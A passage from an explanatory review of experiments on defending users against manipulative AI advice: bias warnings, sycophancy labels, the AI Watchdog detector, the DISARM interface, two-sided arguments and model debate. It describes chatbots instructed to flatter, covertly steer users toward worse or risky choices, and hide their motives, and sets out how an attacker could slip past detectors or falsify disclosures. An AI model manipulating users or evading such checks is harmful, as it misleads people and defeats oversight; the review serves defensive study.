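In these experiments, the researchers treated less persuasion as a success. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when the AI tries to correct a mistake. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, was told to stay truthful and had three rounds to talk them out of it.

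Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Another group read a stronger version, which added the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from that party. A control group saw a blank screen.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group, which received no message, by 0.93 with the milder message and by 0.86 with the stronger one. The stronger message made the correction 28% smaller. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who received the stronger message.

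A warning evidently does not have to be accurate to work. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned Republican and Republicans that it leaned Democratic, and the effects on the two parties did not differ significantly. Anyone who wanted people to ignore good advice from an AI could use the same method.

The transcripts show a reaction like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more, and they showed little sign of losing interest or dismissing the chatbot without engaging. In this case, their counter-arguments defended a mistake, so a notice can make readers more critical without making them more accurate.

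### Warnings about flattery

Chatbots can also mislead people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. After eight turns, participants rated how much they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

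Three of the four groups saw a banner that stayed above the chat, and the control group saw none. One banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The most severe version also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label again had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two flattery warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their interest in using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were, or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

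The results support a weaker claim than the paper's title. The flattery warnings reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only slightly more, 0.11. Only one of these two effects was statistically significant, but that does not establish that they differ. The researchers had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They could do so for only one of the four flattery-warning results, the effect of the most severe warning on people's willingness to repair the conflict.

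The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattering instructions, so it does not show how much influence from flattery there was for the warnings to remove. Earlier research had found that flattery makes people less willing to repair conflicts.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar finding from Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), where warning labels did not reduce the tendency of flattering models to make people overconfident in political discussions.

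### A lesson before using ChatGPT's answers

The smallest of these experiments comes closest to studying explanations of a recommendation. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's worked solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. The students could accept ChatGPT's answer, or reject it and choose one of four others.

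Beforehand, 19 of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its typical errors and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

| | Introduction only | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Discernment (the difference) | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

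The fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance, because with so few students the lesson's true effect could be anything from a fall of roughly 27 points to a rise of 13. The fall in acceptance of right answers was larger and statistically significant. If both estimates are accurate, the lesson would improve decisions only if more than about 71% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

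ChatGPT's mistakes here were ordinary errors, not attempts to mislead, and some were obvious. In a puzzle about a broken scale, its working gave one object a weight of −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer. The lesson did not make students take longer over their decisions. Those who did take longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

Other tests of people's reliance on AI advice have had mixed results. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, reports two experiments by its researchers Peters and Scharlau. Participants classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

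By contrast, Puppart and Aru cite three earlier studies in which a short caution or lesson made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In two of these, people were also less likely to reject correct advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The content of a lesson may matter as much as whether people get one, but these studies differ in too many ways to show what makes a lesson work.

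### The results compared

| Experiment | Notice | Purpose or bias mentioned | When it appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Identity label | No | With the message | No significant effect on a shift of about 9.7 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Identity label | No | Before and during the chat | No meaningful effect on a shift of about 13 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Intent disclosure | Yes, this chatbot's purpose | Before and during the chat | Shift of 6.3 points instead of about 13 |
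| Orchinik and Rand | General warning | Yes, as a possibility | Before the chat | Attitude change about 46% lower |
| Orchinik and Rand | General warning plus direction | Yes, this model's purpose | Before the chat | Not detectably different from the general warning |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Claim of bias against the reader's party | Yes, a political bias | Before the chat | 23% to 28% less correction of mistaken beliefs |
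| Ibrahim and colleagues | Identity label | No | During the chat | No detectable effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattery warnings | A tendency to agree, but no purpose | During the chat | Lower trust, no reliable change in judgement |
| Puppart and Aru | Short lesson | Mainly errors and limitations | Before the task | More right answers rejected, no clear effect on wrong ones |

The sizes in the last column are not directly comparable because the experiments used different scales, models and topics. The 46% for the general warning excludes the version that also named the direction.

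### Why some notices worked and others did not

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their identity label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants knew this. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

However, a label can tell people something new without making a message less persuasive. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did not change how persuasive the message was, apparently because learning who wrote it gave people little reason to discount it.

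A better explanation is that a notice reduces persuasion only if it gives people a reason to suspect the source. This fits the table fairly well, because none of the three identity labels reduced persuasion, while every notice that mentioned a persuasive purpose or a political bias did. It also fits the persuasion knowledge model. But it is partly conjecture, since no experiment changed only whether the notice mentioned a purpose. The intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested also revealed the chatbot's methods, its instructions and its order to conceal them, and any of these could have contributed.

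It is less clear how specific the suspicion has to be. Orchinik and Rand found no benefit from naming the side that the model would argue for, but a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that this comparison was uncertain by about three points either way, nearly as much as the warning's whole effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a claim of bias against the reader's party reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice about bias in no particular direction. However, that notice also mentioned that AI companies try to correct the bias, which may have reassured people. Perhaps naming the direction matters mainly when readers learn from it that the source is against them, but nobody has tested this.

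The flattery warnings may have failed because they described a tendency without giving its purpose. People could read "may agree with and validate you" as an ordinary product flaw. But the chatbot had instructions to take the user's side, and a warning that disclosed those instructions might have worked better.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer another conjectural explanation. They suggest that people find flattery harder to discount than a claim about the world because flattery concerns their view of themselves and works partly by making them feel understood. The warnings in their experiment did not reduce that feeling. But the experiment also differs from the policy experiments in its topic, model, and the wording and placement of its notices, and any of these could explain the different result. Marvel and Ju's finding suggests that a political topic is not enough to make warnings work when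 the model flatters people.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that people use a warning only as an excuse to reject what they already dislike. The effect of their disclosure did not significantly depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

The timing of the notice could matter too. Every notice that reduced persuasion appeared before the conversation, while the flattery warnings appeared only in a banner during it. People may have paid less attention to the banner, or read it after the chatbot had already persuaded them. The identity label in the UK experiment appeared on both a card and a banner and had no effect, so prominence alone cannot explain the results. A simple test would be to show some people the flattery warning on its own page and others the same warning in a banner.

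### Who has to tell the truth

Like a provenance record, an intent disclosure depends on the honesty of the company that deploys the system. Even an honest company's disclosure can be wrong if an attacker changes the prompt or rewrites the explanation without the company's knowledge.

The UK experiment suggests that providers would have a reason not to disclose their intentions fully. People who saw the intent disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it than people who saw only the identity label. A company that fully discloses its intentions could therefore lose influence and goodwill that a competitor with a vague disclosure would keep. If intent disclosures became common, readers might also take a missing one as a sign that a system is neutral, though none of these experiments tested that.

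A general warning does not depend on the provider's honesty. A hospital could write and display it on its own pages, and it would apply even if nobody knew that an attacker had changed the prompt. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, the warning reduced persuasion without giving participants any facts about the model they were talking to.

But the hospital would have to show the same warning above honest and manipulated explanations. A doctor cannot use the warning to tell which ones to distrust, so any improvement in her decisions has to come from how she reads them. An accurate intent disclosure could make her suspicious of the tool that gives manipulated explanations without reducing her trust in the others.

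### What carries over to explanations of a recommendation

The failure of identity labels probably carries over best, because doctors already know that software produces their decision-support tool's explanations.

The reductions in persuasion are harder to apply to advice that can be right or wrong. One policy in the UK experiment was a flat tax, and if someone moves six points towards supporting it instead of thirteen, it is impossible to say whether they have judged it better. A recommendation to take ibuprofen is right or wrong for a particular patient, so a warning should lead the doctor to reject it when it is wrong and accept it when it is right. Orchinik and Rand caution that their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides and that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. They found that people's general trust in AI fell by an average of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale,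 which was not significant, but they did not test whether warned people would still accept good advice.

The format also differs. In a conversation, people who become suspicious can object, ask questions and see how the chatbot responds, and some of the warned participants did argue more. People reading an explanation printed under a recommendation cannot do this. The written messages used by Gallegos and colleagues are more like such explanations, but that experiment tested only authorship labels. None of these experiments tested a general warning or an intent disclosure on a deliberately misleading explanation attached to a recommendation.

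Readers who distrust an explanation may have no opinion of their own to use instead. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students in the two groups rejected wrong recommendations 69 times in total, but then picked the right answer only 22 times (32%). Random guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

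## Alerts and counter-arguments shown beside the answer

A general warning does not help a doctor tell a manipulated explanation from an honest one. An alert is more specific, because it appears only when a detector finds something suspicious in the text she is reading. A counter-argument gives her a reason to doubt the answer. Both could help readers who know too little to judge an explanation themselves, but only if they come from a reliable source that the attacker cannot reach.

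### A program that flags manipulative messages

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a program that displays an animated dog beside a chat window. After each reply from the chatbot, a separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B, checks for five kinds of manipulation:

- flattery;
- favouring one brand over another;
- claiming human feelings or memories;
- slipping in a topic the user never raised;
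- encouraging something harmful, or stating false information as fact.

If it finds one, the dog barks and the screen shows the suspected category with a question for the user to consider. The program does not give a verdict on the chatbot's advice.

In the experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them at five points in each task, and they made a choice after each one. At one point it described a hotel warmly in two or three sentences and gave a rival hotel one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings, which participants could check through a link.

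The table shows how often each group of 30 people followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions and how many of the manipulative messages they themselves flagged.

| Group | Suggestions followed | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
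| Alerts that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Dismissible alerts were the only help that made a statistically significant difference. They reduced compliance by 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 28 by a rough calculation from the published figures. The effect was especially clear in the hotel choice, where half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts.

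Dismissible alerts did not differ significantly from the briefings or from the alerts that required a written reply, so the experiment does not show that they work better than the other kinds of help. With 30 people per group, it also could not establish whether writing a reply helps, hurts or makes no difference.

Overall, 80% of participants flagged no messages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. That may be right, but participants who received alerts may also have seen no point in flagging a message that an alert had already marked.

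Lower compliance is clearly good in the hotel example, but less clearly elsewhere. In the flattery condition, the chatbot complimented the user's taste and then made a suggestion, which may have been sensible. Participants also made choices after ordinary messages, but the paper does not report whether the alerts made them reject those suggestions too. Participants left 18% of the final choices in the two tasks unanswered, and the researchers counted these as resistance. If the unanswered choices were unevenly spread across the groups, they could explain a few of the 18 points.

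### How often the detector was wrong

Llama's verdicts matched the researchers' script for 92% of the 90 messages they used to choose a detector, but for only about 80% during the experiment. Each participant saw 28 messages, 10 of them scripted to be manipulative. In the group with dismissible alerts, the detector caught about 8.7 of these on average and raised about 4.1 alerts on the other 18.

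About a third of the alerts were therefore for messages meant to be harmless. Probably few, if any, of these were manipulative by accident. Two of the researchers checked a sample of messages without knowing the script, and each found manipulation in only 2% of those meant to be harmless.

False alerts are a bigger problem when manipulation is rare. If one message in 20 were manipulative and the detector made errors at the same rates, about five in six alerts would be false, and users might learn to ignore them.

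The scripted manipulation was also unusually easy to detect. The researchers told the chatbot to describe the less favoured option in exactly one plain sentence, and told the detector to look for several sentences about one option and only one about the other. An attacker could avoid this check by making the descriptions equally long. The ibuprofen explanation, which misleads only by omission, might not trigger any of the five categories unless the detector recognised the danger to the kidneys on its own.

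### Alerts based on the manipulator's own plan

Accurate alerts might do much more. To test this, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, took their alerts from the manipulative chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot had to plan which manipulative tactic to use, if any, and which hidden motive it would serve. An interface called DISARM then revealed this plan to the user:

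1. After the third reply, a notice appears that the user cannot skip. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social.
2. From then on, a small tag marks every reply that contains a tactic.
3. Clicking on a reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may affect the reader and which motive it may serve.
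4. A summary that the user can open at any time shows what share of the replies contained tactics and lists the motives found so far.

In the experiment, 488 Americans each asked the chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, and the chatbot tried to raise that rating. The rating rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary chat and by 3.3 points with DISARM. After adjusting for the topic, Smith and colleagues estimated that DISARM reduced the rise by 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

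The proportional reduction of 78% is larger than for any of the notices tested on political chatbots. This may be because DISARM disclosed specific tactics and motives during the conversation. But the researchers tested all its features together, so the compulsory notice may have caused much of the effect.

DISARM also lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. Even so, about 40% of the messages from the DISARM group contained no resistance. Another 28% disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether people with DISARM would still accept good advice from an honest one.

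The main obstacle to using DISARM is that a real attacker would not reveal their plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance, with scores of 0.01 to 0.11.

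The two human coders in the AI Watchdog study agreed far better, at 0.78, probably because the manipulation was easier to spot. The AI Watchdog chatbot followed a script with conspicuous signs of manipulation, whereas Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtler after people in a preliminary study noticed the manipulation. A detector that catches scripted compliments may therefore fail against a more careful attacker.

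### "Sponsored" labels

An accurate label can also fail to change what people do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the steering. In another experiment they cite, by Werner and colleagues (2024), people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

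The shopping result suggests that a notice can fail even when it gives people a reason to suspect the source. A "Sponsored" label reveals a commercial interest, but not the chatbot's instructions to argue for the product. Shoppers may also be so used to the label that they ignore it, or they may not mind it because a sponsored product can be good enough. A hospital should therefore not assume that labelling a recommendation as sponsored by a drug company would make doctors examine it more carefully.

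### Arguments for and against an answer

A system can show readers the case against an answer instead of warning them about its explanation. The experiment on reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also included a group that saw arguments for and against the AI's answer. The problems came from the maths, physics and chemistry papers of an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve such problems. Each judged eight AI answers and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

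The table covers all five groups. False trust is the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that they accepted. The paper gives slightly different acceptance rates in different places, so the columns are not exactly consistent with one another.

| What people saw | False trust | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
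| Answer only | 47.3% | 60.9% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 43.9% | 75.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, although the paper claims that traces and one-sided arguments increased it.

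The paper also claims that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw these arguments were just as accurate as people who saw a trace, and their false trust was only one point lower. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Each group made about 200 judgements, which suggests a margin of error of about 13 points for the difference in false trust between two-sided arguments and either traces or the answer alone. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made several judgements. Two-sided arguments may well help, but this experiment is too small to show it.

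The equal accuracy also depends on half the tool's answers being wrong. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw a trace, but also fewer right ones. If the same acceptance rates held for a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, two-sided arguments would lead to six or seven fewer correct judgements per 100 than traces.

Participants also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they could not, those who saw a trace were slightly more accurate than those who saw two-sided arguments (58.9% against 56.7%). When they thought they might solve it with more time, those who saw two-sided arguments did slightly better. Counter-arguments may mainly help readers who know enough to weigh them, but these differences are also too small to be reliable.

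An example in the paper suggests why. The case against a correct answer to a calculus problem lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting to divide by two, but does not identify any in the solution. A model can write such doubts about any answer, so they do not help a reader who cannot check the calculation.

In the experiment, a single model wrote both sides, so an attacker who controlled it could make the case against the answer weak. This might be worse than showing no counter-argument, because inoculation research suggests that people who have dismissed a weak objection resist stronger ones later. A doctor who had just read a feeble argument against ibuprofen, for example, might take a pharmacist's warning less seriously. Nobody has tested whether this happens with AI explanations.

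### Debate between two models

In a debate, a second model's task is to win the argument for a different answer, so holding back its best objections would hurt its chances. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models defended opposing answers to questions about a long text that the judges could not read. The models could quote from the text, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments.

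Later results were more mixed. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently improve on letting the judges answer alone.

The ibuprofen case seems well suited to debate, because an opponent with access to the patient's file could quote the line about kidney disease that the explanation leaves out. Neither AI Watchdog nor DISARM checks for omissions like this. However, the hospital would have to give the opponent another option to defend, such as paracetamol or no drug. If the file doesn't settle the question, the doctor would again have to judge medical claims she cannot check on the spot.

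### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they accept an AI's answer automatically. In one version, they must make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the methods reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. Later findings are less consistent. In a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

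The written replies in the AI Watchdog experiment were also meant as cognitive forcing. But participants wrote them after reading the manipulative message, which could already have influenced them. The lack of a clear benefit is therefore only weak evidence against making people decide before they read the message.

A doctor who has already written "paracetamol, because of the kidneys" would probably notice the conflict when the tool recommends ibuprofen. The attacker's explanation cannot influence this first decision, because the doctor has not read it yet. If she has no idea what to prescribe, though, she will depend on the explanation as much as before. Deciding first also takes time, so a hospital might require it only for prescriptions that could do serious harm.

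Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. Making explanations easier to check may be a more practical goal for a hospital tool than making doctors think harder. For example, the tool could show the patient's kidney results beside the recommendation so that the doctor would not have to search the file.

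### Fixed templates and extra caution on risky tasks

Fan and colleagues propose limiting how a model phrases its explanations by requiring a template with step-by-step reasoning and explicit statements of uncertainty. They have not tested this, and their own results give some reason to doubt that it would work. A template would mainly remove flattery and sympathy, which readers trusted less anyway. Step-by-step reasoning and statements of uncertainty were among the framings the researchers used to defend wrong answers, so an attacker could easily follow the template.

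A template that controls content might be more useful. If every explanation of a prescription had to include the patient's kidney function and the main reason against the drug, an attacker could not omit kidney disease without leaving a visible gap. He could enter a false value, but software could check it against the patient's file, which is much easier than detecting an omission in free text. The hospital would have to decide in advance which facts matter for each kind of decision, and the template would not protect against the omission of other facts.

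Fan and colleagues also suggest more caution where users are most vulnerable, such as on hard questions and in fields that rely on factual knowledge. The system would describe its uncertainty more fully, add warnings specific to the field, or show contrasting explanations when it detected too much trust. They found that people trusted wrong medical answers slightly more than right ones, which supports paying special attention to medicine.

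However, when a question is hard for the user but easy for the AI, extra caution would mostly make people reject right answers, so the policy should also account for how often the system is wrong on each kind of question. Detecting too much trust is even harder. A system can record that a doctor accepts every recommendation, but it cannot detect that she trusts a particular answer too much without independent evidence that the answer is wrong.

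### Who controls the alert or counter-argument

| Defence | Who supplies it | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watchdog | A separate model | Write text that the detector misses |
| DISARM | The manipulative chatbot's own plan | Falsify the plan |
| Two-sided explanation | One model that writes both sides | Weaken the case against the answer |
| Debate | An opposing model | Instruct the opponent to lose, if he controls both models |
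| Deciding first | The reader | Remove the step, if he controls the screen |
| Fixed template | The hospital or the provider | Fill it with misleading content, or change it if he controls the settings |
| Extra caution on risky tasks | Whoever sets the policy | Classify every task as low-risk |

A dishonest provider could control every defence in the table if it also ran the detector, the opponent and the screen, so a hospital would need to get at least one of the three elsewhere. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a detector with open weights so that someone other than the chatbot's provider could run it. They hope to turn it into a browser extension, which could check the text as it appears on the screen, including anything other software had rewritten on the way.

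An independent detector creates privacy risks because it has to read every message, which in a hospital would include patients' records. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue that it should run on the user's own device, though their prototype does not yet do this because they hosted the model themselves. They also found that people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions. A company that collected the detector's data could learn which users are easiest to steer.

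The detector can also mislead people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty fact-checking alerts turned users away from accurate information. An attacker who took over a detector could do this deliberately, by raising an alert whenever the tool correctly warned against ibuprofen. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is a second layer of persuasion and call for independent audits of both it and the chatbot.
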